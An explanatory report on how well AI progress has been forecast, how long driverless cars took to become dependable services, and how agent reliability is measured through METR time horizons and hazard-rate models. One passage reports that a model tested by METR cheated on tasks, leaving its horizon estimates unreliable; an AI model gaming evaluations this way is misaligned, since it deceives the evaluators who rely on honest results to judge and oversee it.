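The forecasts about mathematics were further off. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates. In 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took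 three. About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026).

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts and the others superforecasters, who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of their questions, on subjects from AI to renewable energy, were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concludes that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that AI results surprised both, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

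| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Four related questions are only weak evidence about forecasting skill, because one burst of progress could have determined all four answers. But superforecasters are accurate partly because they start from base rates, as reference class forecasting does, and here the base rates were misleading.

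One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* scores 421 people on their predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
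| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

They did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

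Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year did not show who was right about the longer term. Similarly, a team that meets its first-year targets has shown it can plan a year's work, but it may be no closer to a discovery it needs in year four.

Predictions may have shifted from optimism to pessimism partly because different people were making them. Enthusiasts volunteered the famous early predictions, while most of the later ones come from surveys and tournaments. People still make bold public predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls that Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected systems better than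 almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The subject matters too, since in 2023 robots were still behind forecasts while language models were ahead of them.

### The institute's later panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new questions every few weeks. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The institute first announced that experts gave a 28% chance of slow AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been slow. It corrected the report after critics pointed out the error.

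The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's later forecasts of when AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022 but now expected faster progress. All three groups also predicted the longest tasks on which AI would succeed 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their medians were between three and three and a half hours, about double the length at the time of the survey. Results at the end of 2026 will test how well people forecast dependability, though a system that fails one time in five is still far from dependable.

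### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over its developers' research during 2027 and is far more intelligent than people by the end of that year. By the time *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028, and in November 2025 he put it at around 2030. He was also very uncertain about superintelligence. In January 2026, he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave the same probabilities for 2028 and 2165.

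During 2026 the predicted dates moved back towards the original ones. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (AI Futures Project, November 2026) reports that all its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which makes Amodei's prediction look less extreme than in 2025. Their main new evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research.

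These dates refer to slightly different milestones, so the size of each revision is approximate and its direction is more informative. An unbiased forecast should move both ways over time, as the Australian Department of Finance expected of its budgets. By that standard, the Project's record is better than that of a team whose finish date moves back a year every year. But such revisions make planning difficult. A funder who started a four-year programme in November 2025, expecting it to finish just before human-level AI arrived, would have learned a year later that it might finish two years too late.

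### Forecasts about invented facts

Few people have made dated predictions about reliability. The best-known predictions are about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, such as citations of nonexistent court cases. In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that developers would largely eliminate hallucinations by 2025. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that it would take a year and a half to two years to greatly reduce the problem, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. The linguist Emily Bender replied that the problem was not fixable, because the models only predict plausible text.

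Measurements from 2025 contradict at least the strongest claims on both sides. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it tested the model with web search on requests typical of ChatGPT users. With extra time to reason, GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its answers, compared with 22% for o3, a model released four months earlier. That is a large improvement on a problem Bender had considered unfixable, but such errors are not close to being eliminated. The airline agent imagined earlier, which is allowed one wrong action in 100,000, would need an error rate almost 5,000 times lower.

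Independent tests showed worse results. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, often with the sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The study tested the free versions of the assistants, and news is a difficult subject because it changes daily.

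The result also depends on whether a model may decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai, later one of RESI's founders, and three colleagues argue that most tests encourage guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. OpenAI illustrated this by comparing two small models on hard factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. The newer one declined to answer 52% of the questions, and was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%. It made about a third as many errors, though it gave no more correct answers. A forecast of an error rate must therefore also state how many questions the system has to answer, because otherwise a team could meet the target with a model that rarely answers.

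### Did capability come early and dependability late?

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. The forecasts give this some support. AI reached high scores in competition mathematics decades before the researchers' median date, but factual reliability was still an unsolved problem when Suleyman's deadline for it passed. Rabanser and colleagues found the same contrast in the models themselves.

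The comparison isn't a fair test of forecasters, though, because the predictions about capability came mostly from surveys and tournaments, while those about hallucinations came from people who were selling language models. If public predictions run about a decade earlier than survey answers, as AI Impacts found, Suleyman's and Altman's dates might have been too early whatever they were predicting. Revenue is also contrary evidence, because customers paid almost twice as much for AI in 2025 as forecasters expected. Either the models were dependable enough for a lot of paid work or the customers were willing to check the results.

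A better test would be to ask the same people, at the same time, when a system will first do a task and when it will do it 99.9% of the time. The researchers' surveys have mainly covered the first question. Until forecasters have a track record on the second, AI beating expectations on benchmarks is not enough reason for a team to shorten its estimate for a reliable system. The Putnam forecast was wrong by a factor of almost four, but it was about the best score a model could reach on an exam, which doesn't show how often the same model will fail at work.

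## Driverless cars and the gap between demonstration and dependable service

The development of driverless cars from working demonstration to dependable public service is better documented than that of any other AI system. By 2010, Google had cars that could drive themselves for a hundred miles on public roads. The public could not hail one without a human driver until 2020, and most cities still have no such service.

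### From desert races to paying passengers

DARPA started the modern effort with a series of races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself, and the best of the 15 starters covered just over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007, six finished a 60-mile course through mock city streets with other traffic.

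Google hired leading members of the winning teams and began its own project in 2009. One early target was to complete ten 100-mile routes on Californian roads without human help, which the team did by autumn 2010. The team could repeat a route until a run succeeded, so the result showed that the car could complete the route but not how often. The routes were also short compared with the distance people typically drive between crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, put the human crash rate in Waymo's first four cities at 4.06 per million miles. That is about one crash every 246,000 miles, or roughly 2,500 times the length of one route.

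In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google's driverless car project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix in 2018, at first with an employee at the wheel, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. That was eleven years after the project began and five years after Mahan's ride.

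Other companies took about as long. Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, gave its first public rides without a driver nine years after its founding. The Chinese company Baidu reached the same point nine years after starting its research, and Amazon's Zoox took eleven years. Tesla said in October 2016 that its new cars had all the hardware for full self-driving, and gave its first rides with no employee in the car in January 2026. The companies that started later had much better machine learning available when they began, but did not finish noticeably faster.

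### Waymo and its rivals in late 2026

Waymo served 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

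*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulators' data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, about 51,000 a day. Waymo (2023) had reported just over 700,000 rides for nearly all of 2023. But its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and the service is much smaller than Waymo once planned. In 2018 it announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguars, to be built within two years, which would be enough for a million trips a day.

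Tesla's driverless service is growing quickly from a small base. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that its cars had driven a million miles without supervision by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July. Waymo had announced its first million more than three years earlier. In December Tesla claimed ten million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the company did not explain whether this included supervised driving. Elon Musk declared victory over Waymo in October after Tesla's cars covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Waymo was still driving seven times as far nationally. Outside America the largest service is probably Baidu's, which reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

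### Promised and actual dates

Several companies announced when the public would be able to ride in driverless cars. The table compares four promises with the first event that roughly fulfilled each. Where a company named only a year, the calculation uses the end of that year as the deadline.

| Promise | Months promised | First fulfilment | Months taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people will ride within five years | 60 | Waymo opens driverless rides in Phoenix, October 2020 | 96 | 1.6 |
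| GM, November 2017: driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | 25 | Cruise charges for driverless rides in San Francisco, June 2022 | 55 | 2.2 |
| Tesla, April 2019: taxis with nobody at the wheel in 2020 | 20 | Rides in Austin without an employee in the car, January 2026 | 81 | 4.0 |
| Ford, August 2016: a mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel in 2021 | 64 | None | – | – |

The P80 uplift from the nuclear reference class roughly doubles a planned duration. Applied to these promises, it would have been enough for Google, slightly too little for GM and far too little for Tesla. No uplift would have made Ford's promise accurate, because Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo, the company developing their driving software, in October 2022.

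The ratios are generous to the companies because they measure only the time until the first small service began. GM had promised to operate on a large scale, which Cruise never did. Musk had predicted more than a million Tesla taxis on the road in 2020, and Tesla has still not reached that number. But these forecasts were public announcements, which may have been bolder than the engineers' own estimates.

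The answer also depends on whether rides with an employee at the wheel count. Waymo began offering these to selected members of the public in Phoenix in April 2017. If they count, Google kept its promise five months early.

### What the work cost

No single figure covers the cost of driverless cars, and the published ones count different things.

| Programme | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
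| Google's project, 2009–2015 | $1.1 billion | Development spending, from a court document |
| Waymo, 2020 to early 2026 | About $27 billion | Money from Alphabet and outside investors, some of it not yet spent |
| Cruise, 2016–2024 | Over $10 billion | GM's spending |
| Argo, 2017–2022 | $2.7 billion | The loss Ford recorded on its stake; Volkswagen lost about €1.9 billion |
| Apple's car, 2014–2024 | Over $10 billion | A press estimate that includes designing the car itself |

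Estimates for the whole field differ even more. In early 2020, The Information, a technology news site, estimated that about 30 companies had spent $16 billion, and that Waymo, Cruise and Uber accounted for roughly half of it. In 2022, Bloomberg reported a McKinsey estimate that investors had put in about $100 billion. The second figure covers more years and counts money that companies had received, whether or not they had spent it on research.

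Google had spent about $1.1 billion by the time of Mahan's ride, and Waymo has since raised about 25 times as much. Much of the later money pays for cars, depots and expansion into new cities rather than reliability, and Alphabet, which owns Waymo, does not publish the split. Still, a funder who had budgeted for a public service based on the cost of the first driverless ride would have run out of money long before 2026.

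### Why the last part took longest

A car that handles ordinary traffic still has to cope with situations its designers have never seen. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, described how one of its cars encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road. The car stopped and waited. But in March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as a bicycle or an unknown object. It discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. The employee responsible for watching the road was looking at a phone.

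Such gaps persist after years of service. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times, including several times after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it.

Companies also had to show that their cars were safe. On the roads in the IIHS study, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so it takes hundreds of millions of miles to prove a lower death rate from road miles alone. Waymo could not drive that far before carrying passengers, so it relies partly on simulation. Its cars also undergo what Waymo (2026) calls a formal safety review, with set acceptance criteria, before they go into service.

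A single serious crash can end a driverless-car programme even if its average safety record is good. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the accident for a side impact. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues name this crash and the Uber crash that killed Herzberg as the two that were enough to shut down programmes. Uber sold its programme in 2020.

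Remote assistance lets a company start before its cars can handle everything. In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can send a question to an employee, who answers or suggests a route but does not steer. Passengers cannot see how much help a car gets, and it can be a lot. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Remote help also creates a new way to fail, because a support team large enough for scattered problems may be far too small when every car has the same problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat such junctions as four-way stops, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that the staff could not keep up. Cars blocked junctions and Waymo suspended the service.

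Finally, each city needs its own preparation. Waymo maps the streets, tests with employees at the wheel, and then admits passengers in stages. In early September 2026 it opened its service in San Diego and Tampa to people who had signed up, and six weeks later to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Rules also differ from place to place. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco area still have supervising drivers because of California's requirements, and Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that the company has concentrated on Texas and Florida, where there are fewer obstacles.

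Preparing a city for driverless service gets faster with repetition. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, then added ten more cities in about two years. Its driverless mileage grew even faster, from 74,000 miles in 2020 to more than 90 million in the first half of 2026. Waymo could correct its mistakes in the first few cities before repeating the work elsewhere.

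### How safe the cars are

The latest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

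The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers. The human baseline comes from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. For the first row, it also adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report.

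The IIHS study independently checked an earlier period. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The crashes that met this test included 64 by driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven very few miles, the rate was 3% higher than the human rate. The Waymo car was clearly not the main cause of 54 of the 64 crashes.

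The two human baselines differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, which covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. If the IIHS study's baseline for all cities, 1.49, replaced Waymo's 3.77, the reduction in injury crashes would be 55% instead of 82%. This comparison mixes different years and cities, and Waymo's count includes injuries too slight for most people to report. Waymo's cars still have a clearly lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the baseline.

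Both comparisons have other limits. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver would be. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. An average human would have had only about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, so Waymo's record of none is weak evidence about deaths. Crash rates also leave out failures that injure nobody, such as blocking a junction. The results apply only to Waymo, because no rival publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

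### What carries over to other AI systems

Physical danger and regulation slowed driverless cars, but they are much smaller obstacles for many software agents. If an agent books the wrong flight, the airline can usually change the booking. A company can therefore sell an agent that fails one time in ten and leave the customer to check its work. The time from demonstration to first sale may be months instead of a decade.

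Selling a system early does not necessarily make it dependable sooner. Tesla took the same course with cars, selling driver assistance that customers had to supervise, and still needed more than nine years to remove the supervisor. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo regards this course as a "false summit". Waymo is a competitor with a reason to criticize Tesla, but IIHS warns that attention fades because watching an automated system is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Clerks who approve an agent's refunds all day could stop paying attention, as the employee in the Uber car did.

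Software agents should be faster to test and fix than driverless cars. A team can run thousands of copies of an agent on simulated requests overnight, without buying a vehicle or mapping a street, and correct a fault in every copy at once. But Waymo also used simulation and updated its whole fleet remotely, and it still took years to find rare situations.

In other ways, making driverless cars reliable was an easier problem than making general-purpose AI agents reliable. Driving has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and a human crash rate to beat can be calculated from police records. Few office tasks have a similar unit or a recorded human error rate. Waymo could also choose the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars operated, while people ask a general-purpose agent to do almost anything.

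An agent's developers can copy that last advantage by restricting what it does. The airline in the earlier example could let its agent handle only simple date changes, pass everything else to a clerk, and add new kinds of request one at a time when the agent's recorded error rate is low enough. The first release would then need much less work than the full programme. The airline would also have to plan for storms that cancel hundreds of flights, when all the affected passengers may need a clerk at once.

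Software loses most of its advantage where an AI system can do serious and irreversible harm, as in running a power grid or controlling medical equipment. Supporters of proof-carrying AI often have such uses in mind, and for these uses the nine to eleven years that driverless cars took is a reasonable starting point for a reference class. However, that range covers only the companies that launched a public service, and leaves out Uber, Argo and Apple, which spent billions of dollars without launching one.

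## What each step up in reliability costs

Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts failures tenfold. In the airline example, the agent supervised by a clerk needs one nine and the unattended agent needs five. A forecaster who knew what each additional nine costs could work out how much more the unattended agent would cost.

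Reliability at each step matters more as tasks get longer, because errors accumulate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and so completes only 36% of twenty-step tasks. With three nines (99.9%) per step, it would complete 98%.

### Does every nine take the same effort?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software from 2017 to 2022, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that every nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He said the team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, which works out to roughly two years each. According to StationLM (2025), which summarises podcasts, Karpathy gives this constant effort as the reason self-driving took a decade.

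Karpathy was speaking from experience, and no company has published what it spent on each nine. Waymo's reports to California's regulator give a rough idea of how long each nine takes. During tests, Waymo's employees took over from the software once every 1,244 miles in 2015, 5,128 miles in 2016, 13,219 miles in 2019 and 29,945 miles in 2020. The first tenfold improvement took about four years, including a fourfold improvement in the first year. Waymo decided which takeovers to count and kept changing where it tested, so the figures can't show whether each tenfold improvement took the same effort.

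Later nines may cost more because the remaining failures are harder to find. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM found that about a third of the faults in the company's software were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Developers tend to find the frequent faults first. After each nine, they need ten times as many runs to see the same number of failures. Diagnosing and fixing a failure may take as much work as before, but finding it costs more unless the team can make its test runs ten times cheaper. Karpathy's rule is most plausible for teams that can do that, for example with simulation or a fast-growing fleet.

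Restricting the task can be much cheaper. If nine-tenths of the airline agent's errors involve group bookings, sending those bookings to a clerk adds a nine of reliability and takes an afternoon to set up.

### Measuring time horizons

The best data on how success rates change come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, which indicates how hard the task is. Agents usually finish several times faster.

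METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The table gives METR's figures for six models, as reported by Metavert.

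| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

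The forecasting panel described earlier expected an 80% horizon of three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026, so Mythos Preview reached that about eight months early. But the horizon estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long.

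Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

In November, METR published results that included longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Metavert puts the doubling time at 129 days for models released since 2023, based on METR's earlier data, and METR (2026) puts it at 196 days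 since 2019.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. In the language of statistics, its hazard rate is constant. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the agent completes half of the tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Setting that equal to a required success rate *q* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at *q*:

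*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*q*)

Since log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent's horizon therefore has to grow 69-fold, which takes about six doublings, before the agent can do with 99% reliability the tasks it now does with 50%. Each additional nine of reliability requires another tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and converts doublings to months at 3.6 months each.

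| Success rate | Horizon | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 1.6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 34 |
| 99.999% | 2 seconds | 16.1 | 58 |

Each nine of reliability after the first takes 12 months. It would take 14 months if horizons doubled every 129 days and 21 months if they doubled every 196 days.

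The model is consistent with Karpathy's view on time but not on cost. Horizons have doubled steadily while AI companies have spent more and more. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced AI models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued and each nine took a year, each would cost the developer 2.4 times as much as the one before. A team that buys access to the models would pay little of this cost.

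### Where the data depart from the model

With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's data it is between a quarter and a tenth. Agents are therefore less dependable on short tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It has an extra parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the hazard rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* significantly below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The horizon formula becomes

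*t* = *h* × (log₂(1/*q*))^(1/*k*)

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that has not failed in the first hour is probably working on a task it can do, so it is less likely to fail in the second.

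METR's own curve is different again. The table shows what each of the three implies for Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is 17.4 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Months per further nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.6 hours | 15 minutes | 12 |
| METR's curve | 3.1 hours | 3 minutes | 15 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 2.6 hours | 54 seconds | 20 |

The time needed to reach five nines depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a typical airline request takes a clerk five minutes, and an agent starts with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The agent would reach five nines on such requests in 26 months with a constant hazard rate, 42 months on METR's curve if it had the same shape as for Mythos Preview, and 64 months on the Weibull curve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on theoretical grounds. He reports that the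 two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of twenty, a wider gap than for Mythos Preview, and concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could invalidate the result. If mistakes in the instructions make 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent can reach 99%. METR expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. If so, the horizon at high success rates grows as fast as the 50% horizon but stays years behind it.

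ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. This is mildly reassuring for the conversion to months, because the time per nine depends on the doubling time and the shape of the curve, not on the horizon.

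In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Lengthening a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current 99% horizons probably lie in or below the flat region, so they could lengthen quickly for a while and then more slowly.

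METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data on how AI performs inside two companies, partly from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a different index of AI capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, so the true gap could be smaller. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that AI falls short on real work. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

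### Are agents becoming more consistent?

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, so it does not show whether an agent would succeed on the same task tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve measures of reliability, which cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures and the harm that failures cause. They tested agents on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks.

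The researchers measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. Most models coped well when tools were made to fail 20% of the time. Many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and does not always use the same one.

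To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was. Recent models' confidence matched their overall success rate better, but on the general-assistant tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. An operator who wants to send only the doubtful cases to a clerk needs an agent that can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In the airline tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

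Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure reliability separately from accuracy, so the slower rise in reliability by these measures does not mean that failures fell slowly. An agent that always fails on the same 40% of tasks is as consistent as one that always fails on the same 10%. A funder who wants to know how often a system does what it should also needs its accuracy figure.

The airline tests also show how hard it is to measure even 99% reliability. The original set had 50 tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the scoring key. A team aiming for 99% would have to check its test more carefully than most benchmark designers do, and pay for those checks before testing anything.

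### The cost of testing for rare failures

Even a perfect test needs many trials to show that a system rarely fails. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

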